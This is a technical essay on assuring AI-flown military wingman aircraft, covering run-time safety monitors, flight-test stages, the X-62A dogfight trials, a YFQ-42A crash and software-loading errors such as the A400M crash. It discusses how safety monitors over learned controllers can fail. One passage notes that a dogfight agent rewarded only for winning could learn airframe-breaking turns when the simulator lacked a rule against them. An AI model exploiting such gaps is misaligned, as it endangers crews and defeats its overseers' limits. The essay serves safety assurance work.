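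Counting saves also takes judgement, because someone has to decide what the pilot would have done unaided. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska* reports that the Air Force Safety Center credited the software with saves in 2016, 2020 and 2021, while Lockheed Martin was definite about only one of the three. It is unusual for a manufacturer to claim less than its customer, which makes the lower figure more believable.

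AFRL estimates that the system can prevent 98% of the crashes in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground, the kind that accounts for 75% of F-16 pilot deaths. This forecast assumes that the system is fitted and running, and some aircraft have crashed when it was not.

The *United States Air Force Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* describes the crash of an F-16C with Auto GCAS that took off in cloud near Osan, South Korea, on 6 May 2023. About 11 seconds after take-off, a partial loss of electrical power cut off valid navigation data. Auto GCAS recorded a failure and could no longer act. The main horizon display kept moving but was wrong, and gave no warning. The pilot became disoriented, came out of the cloud too low to recover, and ejected 710 ft above the ground with minor injuries. The engine and flight controls worked throughout, so this was close to the kind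 of crash Auto GCAS is meant to prevent.

The jet had logged an Auto GCAS failure on 27 April, nine days before the accident. Maintainers replaced the batteries in the navigation unit and checked that they were good, but the same fault appeared on the accident flight. Investigators found no evidence that the repair was relevant and couldn't establish why the power had failed.

Other air forces are still waiting for the system. A Taiwanese F-16V without it crashed into the sea on 6 January 2026, according to NOWnews' *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼？* (2026). Taiwan's older F-16s have analogue flight controls, and Lockheed Martin had to develop a part-digital version before software could take control of the aircraft. A month before the crash, another Taiwanese pilot passed out and fell from 20,000 ft to 6,000 ft before the wingman's radio calls woke them. Huang Yang-te, a former F-16 instructor,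 warned against blaming the January crash on the missing system, because it takes its data from the mission computer and would not have worked if that had failed.

The United States released new flight software for Taiwan's jets in July, and the two sides are testing it, according to the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報 (*F-16「自動防撞地系統」測試中 我曾call美空軍上將要求「加速」*, 2026). Israel has signed a contract worth tens of millions of dollars to equip its F-16s with an automatic system of this kind, according to Maariv (*עסקה בעשרות מיליוני דולרים*).

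### How much testing a monitor saves

In development, Auto GCAS made 1,670 automatic pull-ups over 103 flights without a failure, according to Air Combat Command, which runs the Air Force's fighter units. By the rule of three, that record supports a failure rate of no more than about one in 560 pull-ups. This is far from one in a million, but a wingman crashes only if the learned function makes a dangerous mistake and the monitor then misses it:

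crashes per hour = dangerous mistakes per hour × chance that the monitor misses one

If a wingman's collision monitor had the same record, the learned function could need rescuing about once in 1,800 hours and collisions would still stay below one per million hours. The team could support the 1,800-hour figure with about 5,400 hours in which the monitor never had to step in. A fleet of 150 wingmen would fly those hours in about nine weeks, whereas testing the learned function by itself would take the fleet a century.

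This is the best argument for run-time assurance, but it assumes that the monitor is as reliable when the network goes wrong as it was in its own tests. At Osan, the same fault endangered the pilot and disabled the safeguard, so multiplying the two failure rates would have greatly underestimated the risk. The safety case should identify such shared failures.

Auto GCAS's good record with human pilots doesn't simply carry over to a neural network, because people rarely fly toward the ground by mistake and the system seldom has to act. A network that needed rescuing once an hour would use up the same allowance 1,800 times faster.

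### When the monitor is wrong too

A monitor relies on its sensors and its model of the aircraft, and either can be wrong. If it had the wrong weight for the jet, as the autopilot did in the YFQ-42A crash, it would misjudge an escape. Suppose a jet weighs 20% more than its computer has recorded, so its wings can manage only 4.2 g instead of the 5 g the monitor assumes. Pulling out of the 35-degree dive would then take about 170 ft more altitude than the monitor has allowed.

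Engineers can add a buffer to h to cover errors of a known size, but every buffer makes the monitor step in sooner, and an unnecessary intervention can itself be dangerous. For example, a level turn that would sensibly keep a jet inside a geofence is a poor choice in formation, where another jet may be on the inside of the turn. A wingman may also need to dive below its training floor to avoid a fighter that has turned into it. Singletary and colleagues combine limits by taking the smallest margin, which treats flying 10 ft below the floor as seriously as breaching the geofence. A team could rank the limits so that the wingman gives up the training floor before its distance from a crewed jet, but someone would then have to assure the ranking.

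A collision monitor that keeps aircraft 500 ft apart would prevent the wingman from rejoining. The minimum separation has to shrink when the pilot orders a rejoin and grow again afterwards, which adds a command that can come at the wrong time. Pilots can override Auto GCAS because they are in the aircraft and can see out. Nobody is aboard the wingman, so the programme has to decide whether the fighter pilot should be able to override its monitor, and whether a pilot under attack could do so sensibly.

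A monitor becomes more complex as it has to handle more. Fenn and colleagues warn that choosing between several monitors and backups can become a decision under uncertainty that may need its own learned function, which would be at least as hard to assure as the first. A short program can guard floors, ceilings and geofences because they don't move. Other aircraft in a dogfight are harder to guard against because they move and their pilots may be trying to be unpredictable. Rejoining a cooperative fighter is between the two in difficulty, provided its turns stay within the limits the monitor's designers assumed.

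A monitor can also protect only against hazards that someone has written down. The monitor in the Have Leash study did not cover jet wash, and the one in Guardrails did not cover airspeed. Even for collisions, a distance monitor would deal with only part of the rejoin hazard list. It should intervene when a wingman closes too fast or the pilot is too busy to call it off. It would catch a rejoin onto an occupied position only if it tracked every aircraft in the formation. If it read its minimum distance from the mission plan, an operator who uploaded an old plan would change the distance for both the network and the monitor. If the wingman's clock was wrong, the monitor would misplace the fighter just as the network did and would not intervene.

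## Testing from simulation to front-line units

Flight testers have to look for hazards that nobody programmed the run-time monitor to detect. They start in a simulator, where a mistake does no harm, and add one source of danger at a time: the aircraft's computer, actual flight, a jet with nobody aboard, other aircraft nearby, and finally crews who must also think about fighting a battle.

The manufacturers of American wingmen test their own aircraft, evaluators at Edwards Air Force Base assess them independently, and the Experimental Operations Unit works out whether front-line crews could use them, according to Aerotech News' *Collaborative Combat Aircraft, YFQ-42A takes to the air for flight testing* (2025).

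### What each stage can show

For a wingman that has to rejoin a crewed fighter, the stages work out like this:

| Stage | What it can show about the rejoin | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | How the software handles millions of approaches, including ones that end in a collision | Anything the simulator's authors left out or got wrong |
| Hardware in the loop (the aircraft's own computer, fed simulated signals) | Whether the software keeps up on that computer and its parts exchange data in the same units | How real sensors, air and airframe behave |
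| Ground runs and taxi | Whether the engine, brakes and data link work together, and whether an order to stop reaches the jet | Everything about flight |
| Crewed test aircraft flown by AI | How the software flies in real air, with a pilot ready to take over | How the wingman's own airframe and autopilot respond |
| Uncrewed flight | Whether the actual wingman takes off, follows orders and lands | How it behaves close to other aircraft |
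| Formation | Whether it keeps its distance from a real, moving jet | What happens when the pilot is busy and the sky is crowded |
| Exercise | Whether ordinary crews can use it among many other aircraft | How often rare failures occur |

Teams go through this list more than once. In *Test and Evaluation of Autonomy for Air Platforms*, a handbook for testers at Edwards, Livermore and Leonard (2020) recommend running many short tests and using the analysis of each to plan the next. They also suggest flying immature software on small drones, which are cheaper and do less damage when they crash.

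Formation flying is the first step at which a mistake can kill a fighter pilot, and the handbook describes a gradual approach to it. Testers can combine live aircraft with "virtual" ones, which people fly in simulators, and "constructive" ones, which a computer generates. A real wingman could first rejoin on a computer-generated fighter in an empty sky, then on one that a pilot flies from a simulator on the ground, and finally on a real jet. Southern Maryland News Net's *U.S. Navy Demonstrates AI-Enabled Autonomy for Future Collaborative Combat Aircraft* reports a similar Navy test in December 2025, in which two target drones controlled by Shield AI's Hivemind followed orders from a virtual F/A-18 to defend patrol areas against two simulated enemy aircraft.

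These rehearsals test steering well but barely test sensing, because the computer that simulates the fighter also supplies its position, always accurately and on time. Livermore and Leonard would test the sensors separately. But a wingman whose clock is slightly wrong could pass both tests, because the error matters only when its software combines its own time with a report from another real aircraft.

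### Where the simulator and the aircraft differ

A simulator can get the physics wrong, and it can also leave out a rule. Before its first live AI dogfights, the Air Force trained AI agents, the learned software that flies the jet, through billions of simulated runs. The simulations had no rule against overloading the airframe, and engineers had to add one before live flights began, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*. Without such a rule, an agent rewarded only for winning can learn turns that would break a real jet, because the simulator doesn't penalize them.

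Data timing is another common difference between simulation and flight. *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning* (2026) describes a small aircraft that learned in simulation to intercept another. In training it received data 40 to 50 times a second, but in early flights the data arrived only 10 to 20 times a second. Two jets approaching head-on at a combined 1,200 miles per hour would close by 176 feet between updates at 10 updates a second, compared with 35 feet at 50.

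The interceptor also lost sight of its target, so when an attempt failed, the researchers couldn't tell whether the steering or the camera was at fault. They replaced the real target with a virtual one, a position that existed only in software. The aircraft intercepted it, flying much as it had in simulation, with the same heavy swinging of the rudder. This ruled out the learned controller and left perception as the likely cause. A wingman team could use the same test to diagnose a failed rejoin.

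Simulators also tend to give the software better information than it will have in combat. Search (2025) writes in *Training Environment for High Performance Aircraft Reinforcement Learning* that the agent in the Air Force's dogfight trials received its opponent's state directly, in what may have been fewer than 100 numbers. Search, an Air Force test pilot of uncrewed aircraft, notes that real sensors can produce megabits of data every second. Radar readings of range and speed can be ambiguous, and an infrared camera can lose a jet that doesn't stand out against the sky.

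Another gap arises when a team tests software on one aircraft and fields it on another. *BVR Sim* (2026) examined this for air combat beyond visual range, using a learned policy that trained only on a simulated F-16 and then flew five aircraft types in 960 engagements each. It found that the unchanged policy could keep useful tactics on other types if each aircraft had an inner controller tuned to it. This mildly supports testing mission autonomy on a stand-in, but all five aircraft were simulated, the study measured how often the policy won, and the result depended on the inner controller, which a stand-in does not share with the wingman.

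### Choosing which conditions to fly

Nobody can fly all 100 million combinations of the eight quantities that describe a rejoin. Livermore and Leonard recommend design of experiments, a statistical method for choosing a small set of test points that reveals the most about which conditions matter. They propose three rounds of tests. The first varies many conditions and gives rough answers, the second drops the conditions that make little difference, and the third measures the effect of those that remain.

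If the team tests only a high and a low value for each of the eight quantities, there are 256 combinations. Sixteen well-chosen combinations are enough to estimate the effect of each quantity by itself, but not to separate the effects of pairs. For example, a fast approach and a hard turn by the fighter may each be harmless alone but cause a collision together. Separating the effects of every pair takes 64 approaches, or 16 sorties at four approaches per sortie.

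The method assumes that behaviour between the tested values resembles behaviour at them. This is reasonable for an airframe below its limits but risky for a neural network, which can do well at both extremes and badly in between. The method also can't vary a condition that nobody listed.

Flights are therefore most useful as a check on the simulator. The team predicts the result at each test point and then flies it. If the two match, there is some reason to trust the simulator in nearby cases that nobody will fly. Livermore and Leonard expect most test points to stay in simulation on this basis. A mismatch is more useful than a match because it shows where the simulator is wrong, and a team would do well to fly the cases in which the simulated wingman came closest to a limit.

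Whether mission autonomy software has behaved correctly is often a matter of judgement, so the handbook adapts the way squadrons grade pilots. Several instructors would score the software from 0 to 4 on elements such as risk management, communication and awareness of airspace. A separate mark, D for dangerous, ends the test at once as a failure. An evaluator could give a D even if the software broke no limit, for example because it behaved unpredictably around crewed aircraft. Instructors can catch problems this way that a distance measurement would miss. But when they pass a student, they rely on knowing how people generalise from one situation to the next, and nobody knows this about neural networks.

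### The X-62A dogfights

The X-62A, a two-seat F-16 that can imitate other aircraft, has made the best-documented flights by a fighter using machine-learning software. The Air Force Test Pilot School flew it in Air Combat Evolution, a programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. The aircraft made 21 flights between December 2022 and September 2023, ending with mock dogfights against a crewed F-16.

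Two pilots aboard the jet could disconnect the AI without relying on the AI itself. The agents sent their commands into an isolated part of the flight controls, and software limits known as "safety trips" kept the aircraft within its flight envelope, away from the ground and clear of other aircraft, according to TWZ's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air* (2024). The agents also had to obey the training rules that human pilots follow in practice combat.

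The test team increased the danger in steps. The agent flew defensively at first, then attacked, and finally met the other jet nose to nose. Kohler (2024) reports in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* that the two jets came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. That is probably their combined closing speed, which would put them a little over one second from a collision.

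The safety pilots never used the disconnect switch during the dogfights, and the agents broke no training rules. Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, who managed the programme for DARPA, said the pilots had not needed to take control during the earlier flights either. Defense One's *An AI took on a human pilot in a DARPA-sponsored dogfight* (2024) reports that officials would not say who won but did mention some behaviour they had not expected. The announcements don't report how often the automatic limits activated, so the public record doesn't show whether the agents stayed within the limits by themselves or were repeatedly held back by them.

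Engineers changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over the 21 flights. They reprogrammed the agents nearly every day, loaded changes while the jet waited beside the runway, and switched between versions in the air. This rapid reprogramming was the programme's most useful result for developers, but it makes the flights weaker evidence for any one agent, since few versions can have flown more than a handful of times. The trials are much better evidence for the safety measures around the agents. The test team used two pilots, independent limits and a gradual build-up to fly changing, unproven software close to another crewed jet without hurting anyone.

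Search reports that this arrangement requires dozens of organisations, months of planning and millions of dollars in flying time for one hand-built aircraft. A team from the Air Force and MIT took six months to get a new kind of network from training to live flight, which was fast by the programme's standards.

### Live sensors and ordinary F-16s

In May 2024, Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall rode in the front seat of the X-62A while an AI agent fought a simulated threat, and neither he nor the safety pilot touched the controls, according to the U.S. Air Force's *SECAF Kendall experiences VISTA of future flight test at Edwards AFB*. Singletary and colleagues flew their Guardrails tests on the same aircraft that September. The X-62A has also flown an agent that evades missiles, in a project that involved test school students from the writing of the threat scenario onwards, according to Army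 Recognition's *U.S. Air Force's X-62A aircraft hosts Lockheed Martin's tactical AI*.

The main weakness of the dogfights was the agent's dependence on data from its opponent. The HAVE HEAT campaign addressed this in April 2026 by having the agent steer the X-62A with an infrared sensor that fighters already use. The agent flew 27 intercepts in eight flights against a live target, according to Lockheed Martin (2026), which made the sensor. Military Aerospace's *Edwards AFB upgrades X-62 VISTA into open autonomy testbed* reports that the target was a T-38 training jet.

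This is progress towards a wingman that can find other aircraft by itself. Even if all 27 attempts succeeded, the true failure rate could still be about one in ten. An infrared sensor also measures direction far better than distance, and distance matters most in a rejoin. Engineers plan to add a radar to the X-62A next, which should help.

A parallel campaign, HAVE HOLIDAYS, put another supplier's agent on the jet and tested stronger rules to keep it within limits the operators set. The team finished all ground tests for both campaigns within three months, according to Kohler (2026) in *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*.

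The Air Force has also begun to fit AI to ordinary F-16s, in a programme called VENOM. When the first jets arrived at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida in 2024, the Air Force planned to convert six. Simulation began that year, followed by months of ground tests of the engines, the new equipment and the aircraft's fitness to fly. In June 2026 pilots flew the modified jets to check that they still worked properly, and in July an AI agent took control in the air, according to DVIDS's *VENOM program progresses to piloted flights, autonomy tests* (2026). A pilot stays in the cockpit and can switch between human and AI control.

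Engineers automated the F-16's flight controls and sensors without changing its core software, according to DARPA (2026). This makes the safety case considerably easier, because the fleet has flown for years with the software that keeps the jet stable, and the team has to assess only the kit and the agent. Neither announcement gives the number of AI-flown sorties or how often pilots took over. DARPA next intends to use the aircraft to test several agents at once in fights beyond visual range.

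Saab has run comparable trials in Sweden. In November 2026, Airforce Technology's *Saab tests in-house AI agent in Gripen E beyond-visual-range trials* reported that the company's own agent, trained in simulation, had controlled a Gripen E fighter, rather than a special test aircraft, during simulated long-range combat. Saab stresses that it built in safety from the start, but has released no figures that would let outsiders judge that claim.

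### The loss of a YFQ-42A

A YFQ-42A crashed on 6 April 2026 after its autopilot miscalculated its weight and centre of gravity. It came down shortly after take-off, near an airport that General Atomics owns in the California desert. Nobody was hurt, but the jet was destroyed. After a joint review with the Air Force, General Atomics changed the software, technical authorities endorsed the change, and the type flew again on 21 May. The Air Force ordered the design into production 27 days later.

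The autopilot is part of the flight autonomy, the software that keeps the jet in the air. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *YFQ-42A Collaborative Combat Aircraft Returns to Flight with Software Fix After Crash* (2026) stresses that this is separate from the mission autonomy, the "AI pilot" that Collins Aerospace and Shield AI were developing for the programme. Nothing in the public account suggests that a learned function played any part, so the crash is not evidence that AI is unsafe to fly. But because the flight software failed, the crash is a warning about the usual plan for making AI safe, which assumes that the flight software is reliable enough to catch the mission software's mistakes.

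Trimble describes the new autopilot as a "non-linear inversion" design. Such a controller uses a mathematical model of the aircraft to work backwards from the desired motion to the control movements that should produce it, so errors in the model directly cause errors in those movements.

If the computer's figure for the jet's weight is 10% too low, it commands 10% too little lift for level flight, and the jet starts to sink, descending about 3 feet per second faster every second. After five seconds it is 40 feet low and descending at 16 feet per second. At 20,000 feet that hardly matters, and the autopilot's feedback would normally correct it, but just after take-off the jet has little height to spare. An error in the centre of gravity can be worse. If the weight sits further back than the computer's figure, the jet is less stable, and the same movement of the controls swings the nose further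 than intended. Such an error could bring down a jet, but the investigators have not said publicly that it happened this way.

The explanation in public amounts to a phrase in a press release and some remarks by the manufacturer's president. It leaves out most of what another programme would need to avoid the same accident:

- whether someone entered a wrong figure, or the software computed a wrong one from correct figures
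- whether that flight carried an unusual load of fuel or equipment
- why earlier flights and ground tests had not exposed the error
- whether any independent monitor was on board, and what it did
- whether mission autonomy was running at the time

The company's president, David Alexander, gave the figure of about 43 flights for the autopilot in an interview after the type had resumed flying, so the number before the crash may have been lower.

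The Air Force had chosen to take risks in testing so that crews would face fewer in operations. Brigadier General Timothy Helfrich, then a colonel, said in Breaking Defense's *General Atomics CCA drone returns to flight* that the response to the crash "validates our approach". His view has considerable merit, since the aircraft came down in a desert with nobody aboard, the review found a cause within weeks, and the fix came before any squadron depended on the jet. The programme also had a second design, the YFQ-44A, flying that same week.

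A harsher reading is that the programme skipped or rushed a basic check. Weight and balance are among the oldest calculations in aviation, and ground crews can put a jet on scales. Helfrich said the team had "pushed the envelope", but the minutes after take-off are an odd time to do that. Alexander said, "The customer says move quick, and we're moving quick," which suggests the team was under pressure to work fast.

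A good simulation might not have caught the error. If the engineers had given the simulator the same wrong weight as the autopilot, their weights would have matched and every simulated flight would have gone well. Only a comparison with the real aircraft, on scales or in careful early flights, would have exposed the error. Livermore and Leonard describe a related problem in which flight testers rarely get a design changed because of a predicted hazard and usually have to wait until something odd happens in a test.

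Helfrich and the critics can both be right, because he is arguing about where the accident happened and they are arguing about whether it had to happen at all. Taking risks in testing is worthwhile when a crash teaches engineers something they could not have learned from a cheaper test. Whether this crash did so depends on why the earlier checks missed the error, which the Air Force and General Atomics have not explained. Until they do, Helfrich's phrase "failing forward" is better supported as a description of the recovery than of the crash.

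### Formation flights and exercises

Mission software reached the wingmen themselves in stages. Taylor (2026) reported in *Autonomy software flight test completed on YFQ-44A aircraft by Shield AI* that when Hivemind first flew on a YFQ-44A in February 2026, it completed test points for handling mission changes in flight and for some initial combat behaviours. In October, Hivemind carried out directives from an F-22 pilot. Less than three weeks later, it flew several wingmen at once.

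That multi-aircraft flight took place on 26 October, and Shield AI announced it in November. The wingmen flew in formation and carried out tactics against air targets beyond visual range. *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* (Stassis, 2026) calls this a first for collaborative combat aircraft. According to UA.News' *US Air Force semi-autonomous drones fly in formation for the first time*, Shield AI did not say how many aircraft took part or what types they were. The most important missing figure for safety is the spacing between aircraft. Formations for long-range combat can be miles wide, so a flight like this may show that wingmen can coordinate without showing that they can fly close together.

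In exercises, the aircraft operate among people who did not design the test. In July 2026 the Experimental Operations Unit flew YFQ-44As from Creech Air Force Base in Nevada for several days, alongside crewed aircraft in local airspace and in simulated combat scenarios, according to Military Embedded Systems' *Semi-autonomous combat aircraft tested in U.S. Air Force distributed operations exercise* (2026). The Air Force's independent operational testers watched and collected data. MeriTalk's *Air Force Tests Collaborative Combat Aircraft in Operational Exercise* reports that their commander, Brigadier General Jesse Friedel, said exercises run by front-line units could inform fielding decisions far earlier than usual.

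Early data from real users are valuable, particularly for finding problems nobody had thought of, but they are hard to interpret. In a planned test, engineers change one thing at a time and can repeat a test point that went wrong. In an exercise, weather, radio traffic, operator fatigue and software all vary together, and a near miss may have several causes that nobody can reproduce.

Larger exercises include more of these combinations. Australia's MQ-28 took part in Valiant Shield, a multinational exercise in the Pacific, from 22 June to 1 July. AVweb's *Boeing MQ-28 Flies With U.S. Air Force In Indo-Pacific Exercise* (2026) reports that it flew alongside F-35s, F-15EXs, tankers and radar aircraft, and was the first aircraft of its kind to join the exercise. Boeing said the exercise had provided information on deploying and sustaining the jet, but gave no results on how safely the jet had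 shared the airspace.

The American wingmen joined Emerald Flag, an exercise led by the test wing at Eglin, in December. Trevithick and Altman (2026) report in *USAF ‘Fighter Drones’ Fly Cross-Country To Their First Large Scale Exercise* that two YFQ-42s and two YFQ-44s flew about 1,785 miles from Creech to Tyndall Air Force Base in Florida. Neither type can refuel in the air. The trip also tested flying uncrewed jets outside military ranges, though Trevithick and Altman assume that crewed aircraft escorted them. Helfrich had promised "different manned fighters in the mix", according to Defense Daily's *USAF Plans Participation of Early CCA Production Aircraft In Emerald Flag*.

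Lieutenant Colonel Lyndon Bartlett, the Experimental Operations Unit's director of operations, described the aims in September. The wingmen would join fourth- and fifth-generation fighters in an attack on enemy air power, and the unit would try the whole chain of CCA operations live for the first time. Bartlett expected the trial to be small. The unit would check, among other things, whether the radio worked and whether the pilot's "target" button did what it should. Bartlett thought lessons about trust would be just as valuable.

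By 3 December the aircraft had reached Florida, and the Air Force had released no results. When it does, a report that the wingmen completed their missions will be only weak evidence that they are safe. An assurance team would want to know how many hours the wingmen spent near crewed aircraft and at what distance, how often a monitor or a person had to intervene, and how often the data link dropped. It would also need the exact configuration of each jet, because Defense Daily described the aircraft due to take part as early production models, while Trevithick and Altman call them by their prototype names.

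## Maintaining, loading and releasing the aircraft

Before each wingman took off at Emerald Flag, people on the ground loaded it with a particular set of software files, fuel and stores. Flight-test results apply to a jet only if it matches the tested design and is in good repair, so somebody has to check both and sign for them before each flight. Air forces call this releasing the aircraft.

### Who signs for the jet

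In the US Air Force, maintainers record every inspection and defect in a set of forms kept for each aircraft. A defect that makes the aircraft unsafe gets a red X, and the aircraft may not fly until an authorised person clears the mark. Before a flight, a senior maintainer reviews the forms and signs the "exceptional release", which is routine despite its name. The pilot then reads the same forms, walks round the aircraft and accepts it. Britain's armed forces use a similar logbook, the Form 700.

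The pilot's acceptance is a useful check because it comes from outside the maintenance team, from the person most at risk if the team made a mistake. An uncrewed wingman has no pilot aboard, and although a ground operator can sign instead, the operator does not share that risk. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, Anduril lists "clearances" among the tasks that the Experimental Operations Unit took over in April 2026, but does not say who gave them.

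The fighter pilot is most at risk from a badly prepared uncrewed wingman but may never see it on the ground. Colonel Helfrich told the Air & Space Forces Association panel that CCAs will not have to take off from the same places as crewed aircraft. The pilot would be relying on a release signed at another airfield. Before the rejoin, the wingman could send a short record over the data link listing its software versions, mission plan, weight and open defects. The fighter's tablet could compare this record with the pilot's briefing and block the rejoin if they differ.

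### Checks without a pilot

A release covers roughly the same items for crewed and uncrewed jets, but many of the pilot's checks need a new owner.

| Item | What must be true of this jet | What a pilot does | Who or what can do it on a wingman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure, controls and engine | No cracks, leaks, loose panels or damaged blades, and no overdue inspections | Walks round, moves the stick while a ground crew member watches the surfaces, reads the engine gauges | A maintainer walks round; software moves the surfaces and compares engine readings with limits |
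| Sensors | Covers off, probes dry, navigation aligned, cameras pointing where the software assumes | Compares instruments with each other and with the known parking spot | A maintainer removes covers; software makes the comparisons |
| Software and model | Every file is the approved version for this airframe | Reads a version number on a display | The jet reports what its own memory holds, and a loader compares it with the approved list |
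| Mission data | Airspace, separation distance and lost-link route are today's | Steps through the plan beside the briefing notes | The ground operator, then a second person with the fighter pilot's briefing |
| Fuel, stores and weight | The autopilot's weight and balance match what is aboard | Counts the weapons, reads the fuel gauge, checks acceleration on the runway | Loaders report what they fitted; software checks the result against acceleration |
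| Links and flight termination | Orders arrive, the jet obeys "stop", and the termination device answers only its own signal | Checks the radios, and can take over if all else fails | The ground operator sends test orders; range staff test the device |

Sensors can pass an inspection and still be wrong. In February 2008 a B-2 bomber crashed on take-off in Guam because moisture had distorted the calibration of its air-pressure sensors. The flight computers calculated the wrong speed and angle and pitched the nose up sharply, and the bomber stalled. Both pilots ejected. Some maintainers knew that heating the sensors before calibration would dry them, but the standard procedure did not include this step. A maintainer would also be unable to see that an infrared sensor was mounted half a degree off, an error that would place a fighter a mile away about 46 feet to one side of its true position.

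For software, the jet can compute each file's checksum, a long number that changes if even one weight in a neural network changes. The loader compares it with the checksum supplied with the approved version. The jet has to compute it from its own memory after loading, because a correct file on the laptop doesn't show that the transfer worked. Airliners already keep some of this record. Airbus (2012) showed accident investigators that the A380 stores its configuration history and a list of the software on board.

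The common interface is meant to let mission software move between aircraft types, so a maintainer's laptop could hold approved products for two airframes, and the maintainer could load a correct file onto the wrong jet. The approved list therefore has to name the aircraft as well as the version.

Mission data should be checked for implausible values as well as for the right date. In December 1999 a Global Hawk, a large American reconnaissance drone, landed safely at Edwards, but its mission plan contained a taxi speed of 155 knots. It taxied at that speed and its nose gear collapsed. A pilot would have ignored the figure. A wingman's flight autonomy should reject any planned taxi speed above a fixed limit.

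The weight recorded in an aircraft's computer depends on several people reporting correctly. If a jet weighs 5,000 lb with two missiles of about 350 lb each, and nobody updates the computer after the missiles are loaded, the autopilot will use a weight that is 14% too low. The autopilot of the YFQ-42A that crashed in April also had the wrong weight. Fighter pilots guard against such errors by comparing their speed at a set point on the runway with a figure they calculated beforehand. The jet in this example would accelerate about 14% more slowly than predicted and need about 16% more runway to reach a given speed. Software could make the same comparison and stop the take-off if the jet was too slow.

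A flight-termination device brings down a drone that nobody can control. Testers have to show that it works and that only the intended command can trigger it. In March 1999 a Global Hawk crashed in California after it received a termination signal from a test at the Nellis range in Nevada, because nobody had properly coordinated the frequencies. Staff at Edwards did this work for the YFQ-44A before the April 2026 exercise, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Edwards hosts Collaborative Combat Aircraft exercise* (2026). A remote airstrip would have no such staff, so someone elsewhere would have to do the work before the jets arrived.

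### The engine data that vanished at Seville

On 9 May 2015 an Airbus A400M, a four-engine military transport ordered by Turkey, took off from Seville on its first flight. Three engines stopped responding within minutes, and the aircraft crashed in a field, killing four of the six people aboard. Spanish military investigators finished a confidential report in 2017, and *Airbus knew of software vulnerability before A400M crash* (Hepher, 2017) describes extracts that Reuters saw.

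Each engine's computer needs a small set of numbers called torque calibration parameters, without which that engine's readings are effectively meaningless. The numbers are unique to each engine, according to The Irish Times' *Spain plane crash may have been due to missing data*. When Airbus workers installed the engine software, the first attempt failed and wiped the numbers from three engines. A later upload did not restore them.

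The A400M's design gave no cockpit warning until the aircraft was 120 metres up, so the pilots could not have known about the fault before takeoff. Regulators had reviewed this design in 2014 and accepted it, because a failure seemed unlikely and the installation procedure included extra checks. The aircraft's approval therefore depended on people loading the software correctly.

After lift-off, three engines froze at their power setting and only the fourth responded to the throttle, according to Airbus' *Statement regarding Accident Information Transmission (AIT) to A400M operators*. Controllers had told the crew to stay at 1,500 feet, so the crew pulled the throttles back. The three engines dropped to idle and stayed there. The computers were designed to do this to keep a fault in a single engine from causing more damage. "Nobody imagined a problem like this could happen to three engines,"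 a person who knew the project told Reuters.

Engineers might not have imagined this failure because it would be extremely unlikely if the engines failed independently. Suppose a bad load wipes an engine's data once in 10,000 installations. The chance of exactly three of the four engines losing their data would then be about four in a trillion. But the same workers loaded all the engines with the same equipment, so a fault in the process could affect several at once, and the real chance could be close to one in 10,000.

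Europrop International, the consortium that makes the engines, had warned Airbus and EASA in October 2014 that installation errors could erase engine data and that technicians might get no warning before take-off. Although the warning concerned human error and the investigators attributed the loss to a technical fault, they still found the response inadequate and concluded that the warning should have led to a fuller risk analysis of the installation. They also recorded a dispute over who should have loaded the software. Europrop claimed authority under civil rules, Airbus claimed it under military rules, and Spanish officials sided with Airbus.

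Several checks could have caught the missing numbers on the ground:

1. **Treat a failed load as a grounding defect.** Maintainers would mark the jet unfit to fly, load everything again from the beginning and clear the defect only after reading the files back.

2. **Compare each engine's numbers with its own record card.** A version check would not be enough, since the right software can be present while the calibration is missing. In helicopters with a Safran engine, reports of differences between the figures in the avionics and those on the engine's log card led to the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Safran Helicopter Engines, S.A* (2023).

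3. **Block take-off when the numbers are missing.** The engine computer could refuse to start, or at least warn the crew before the aircraft moves. This is the best of the four because nobody has to remember it.

4. **Don't load every engine in one session.** Airlines whose twin-engine jets cross oceans try to keep one mechanic from doing the same job on both engines during the same visit. A gap between loads would give the crew at least two good engines if a load went wrong.

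Running the engines on the ground would probably not have helped, because they produced enough power for take-off.

Ten days after the crash, Airbus told operators to check every engine's control unit before the next flight and to do further checks whenever they replaced an engine or its control unit, FlightGlobal reported. Marwan Lahoud, then Airbus's strategy chief, told the newspaper Handelsblatt that the company had "a serious quality problem in the final assembly", according to International Business Times UK.

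Military aircraft also get weaker central instructions after a fault appears. According to EASA's *Explanatory Statement for Absence of AD document* (2016), the agency sends its directives on the A400M's engine to military authorities as recommendations, because no civil aircraft uses that engine. Each country's authority then issues its own binding version. Countries that buy the same wingman could end up with different checks for the same fault.

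The American wingmen are more exposed to this kind of error than the A400M was, because each has a single engine. They also combine products from an aircraft manufacturer, an engine manufacturer and a mission software company, and an air force unit does some of the loading. Before the first load, the programme should name one party that is responsible for everything loaded onto the jet's computers.

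### Working beside a jet with no driver

While armourers work under a crewed fighter, its pilot keeps both hands in view so they can see that nobody is touching a switch. An uncrewed wingman can't give that signal, and the operator who can start it may be out of sight with a laptop. A good substitute would be a switch on the airframe that physically cuts the software's control over the engine, brakes, control surfaces and weapons. Each person working on the jet would put a personal lock on the switch, and nobody could start the jet until the last lock came off. A light on the jet should show whether its software is in control.

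Taxiing has a similar problem, because an operator needs time to notice a person in the way and send a stop order:

stopping distance = speed × delay + speed² / (2 × braking)

Suppose it takes two seconds in total to notice a person and send the stop order, and the brakes slow the jet by 10 feet per second each second. The jet would stop in about 83 feet from 15 knots and about 173 feet from 25 knots. If it detected the person itself and braked within half a second, it would stop from 25 knots in about 110 feet. Crews can use such figures to set how far people must stand from the taxi route. They should measure the delay with the link at its worst and plan for the case in which the stop order never arrives.

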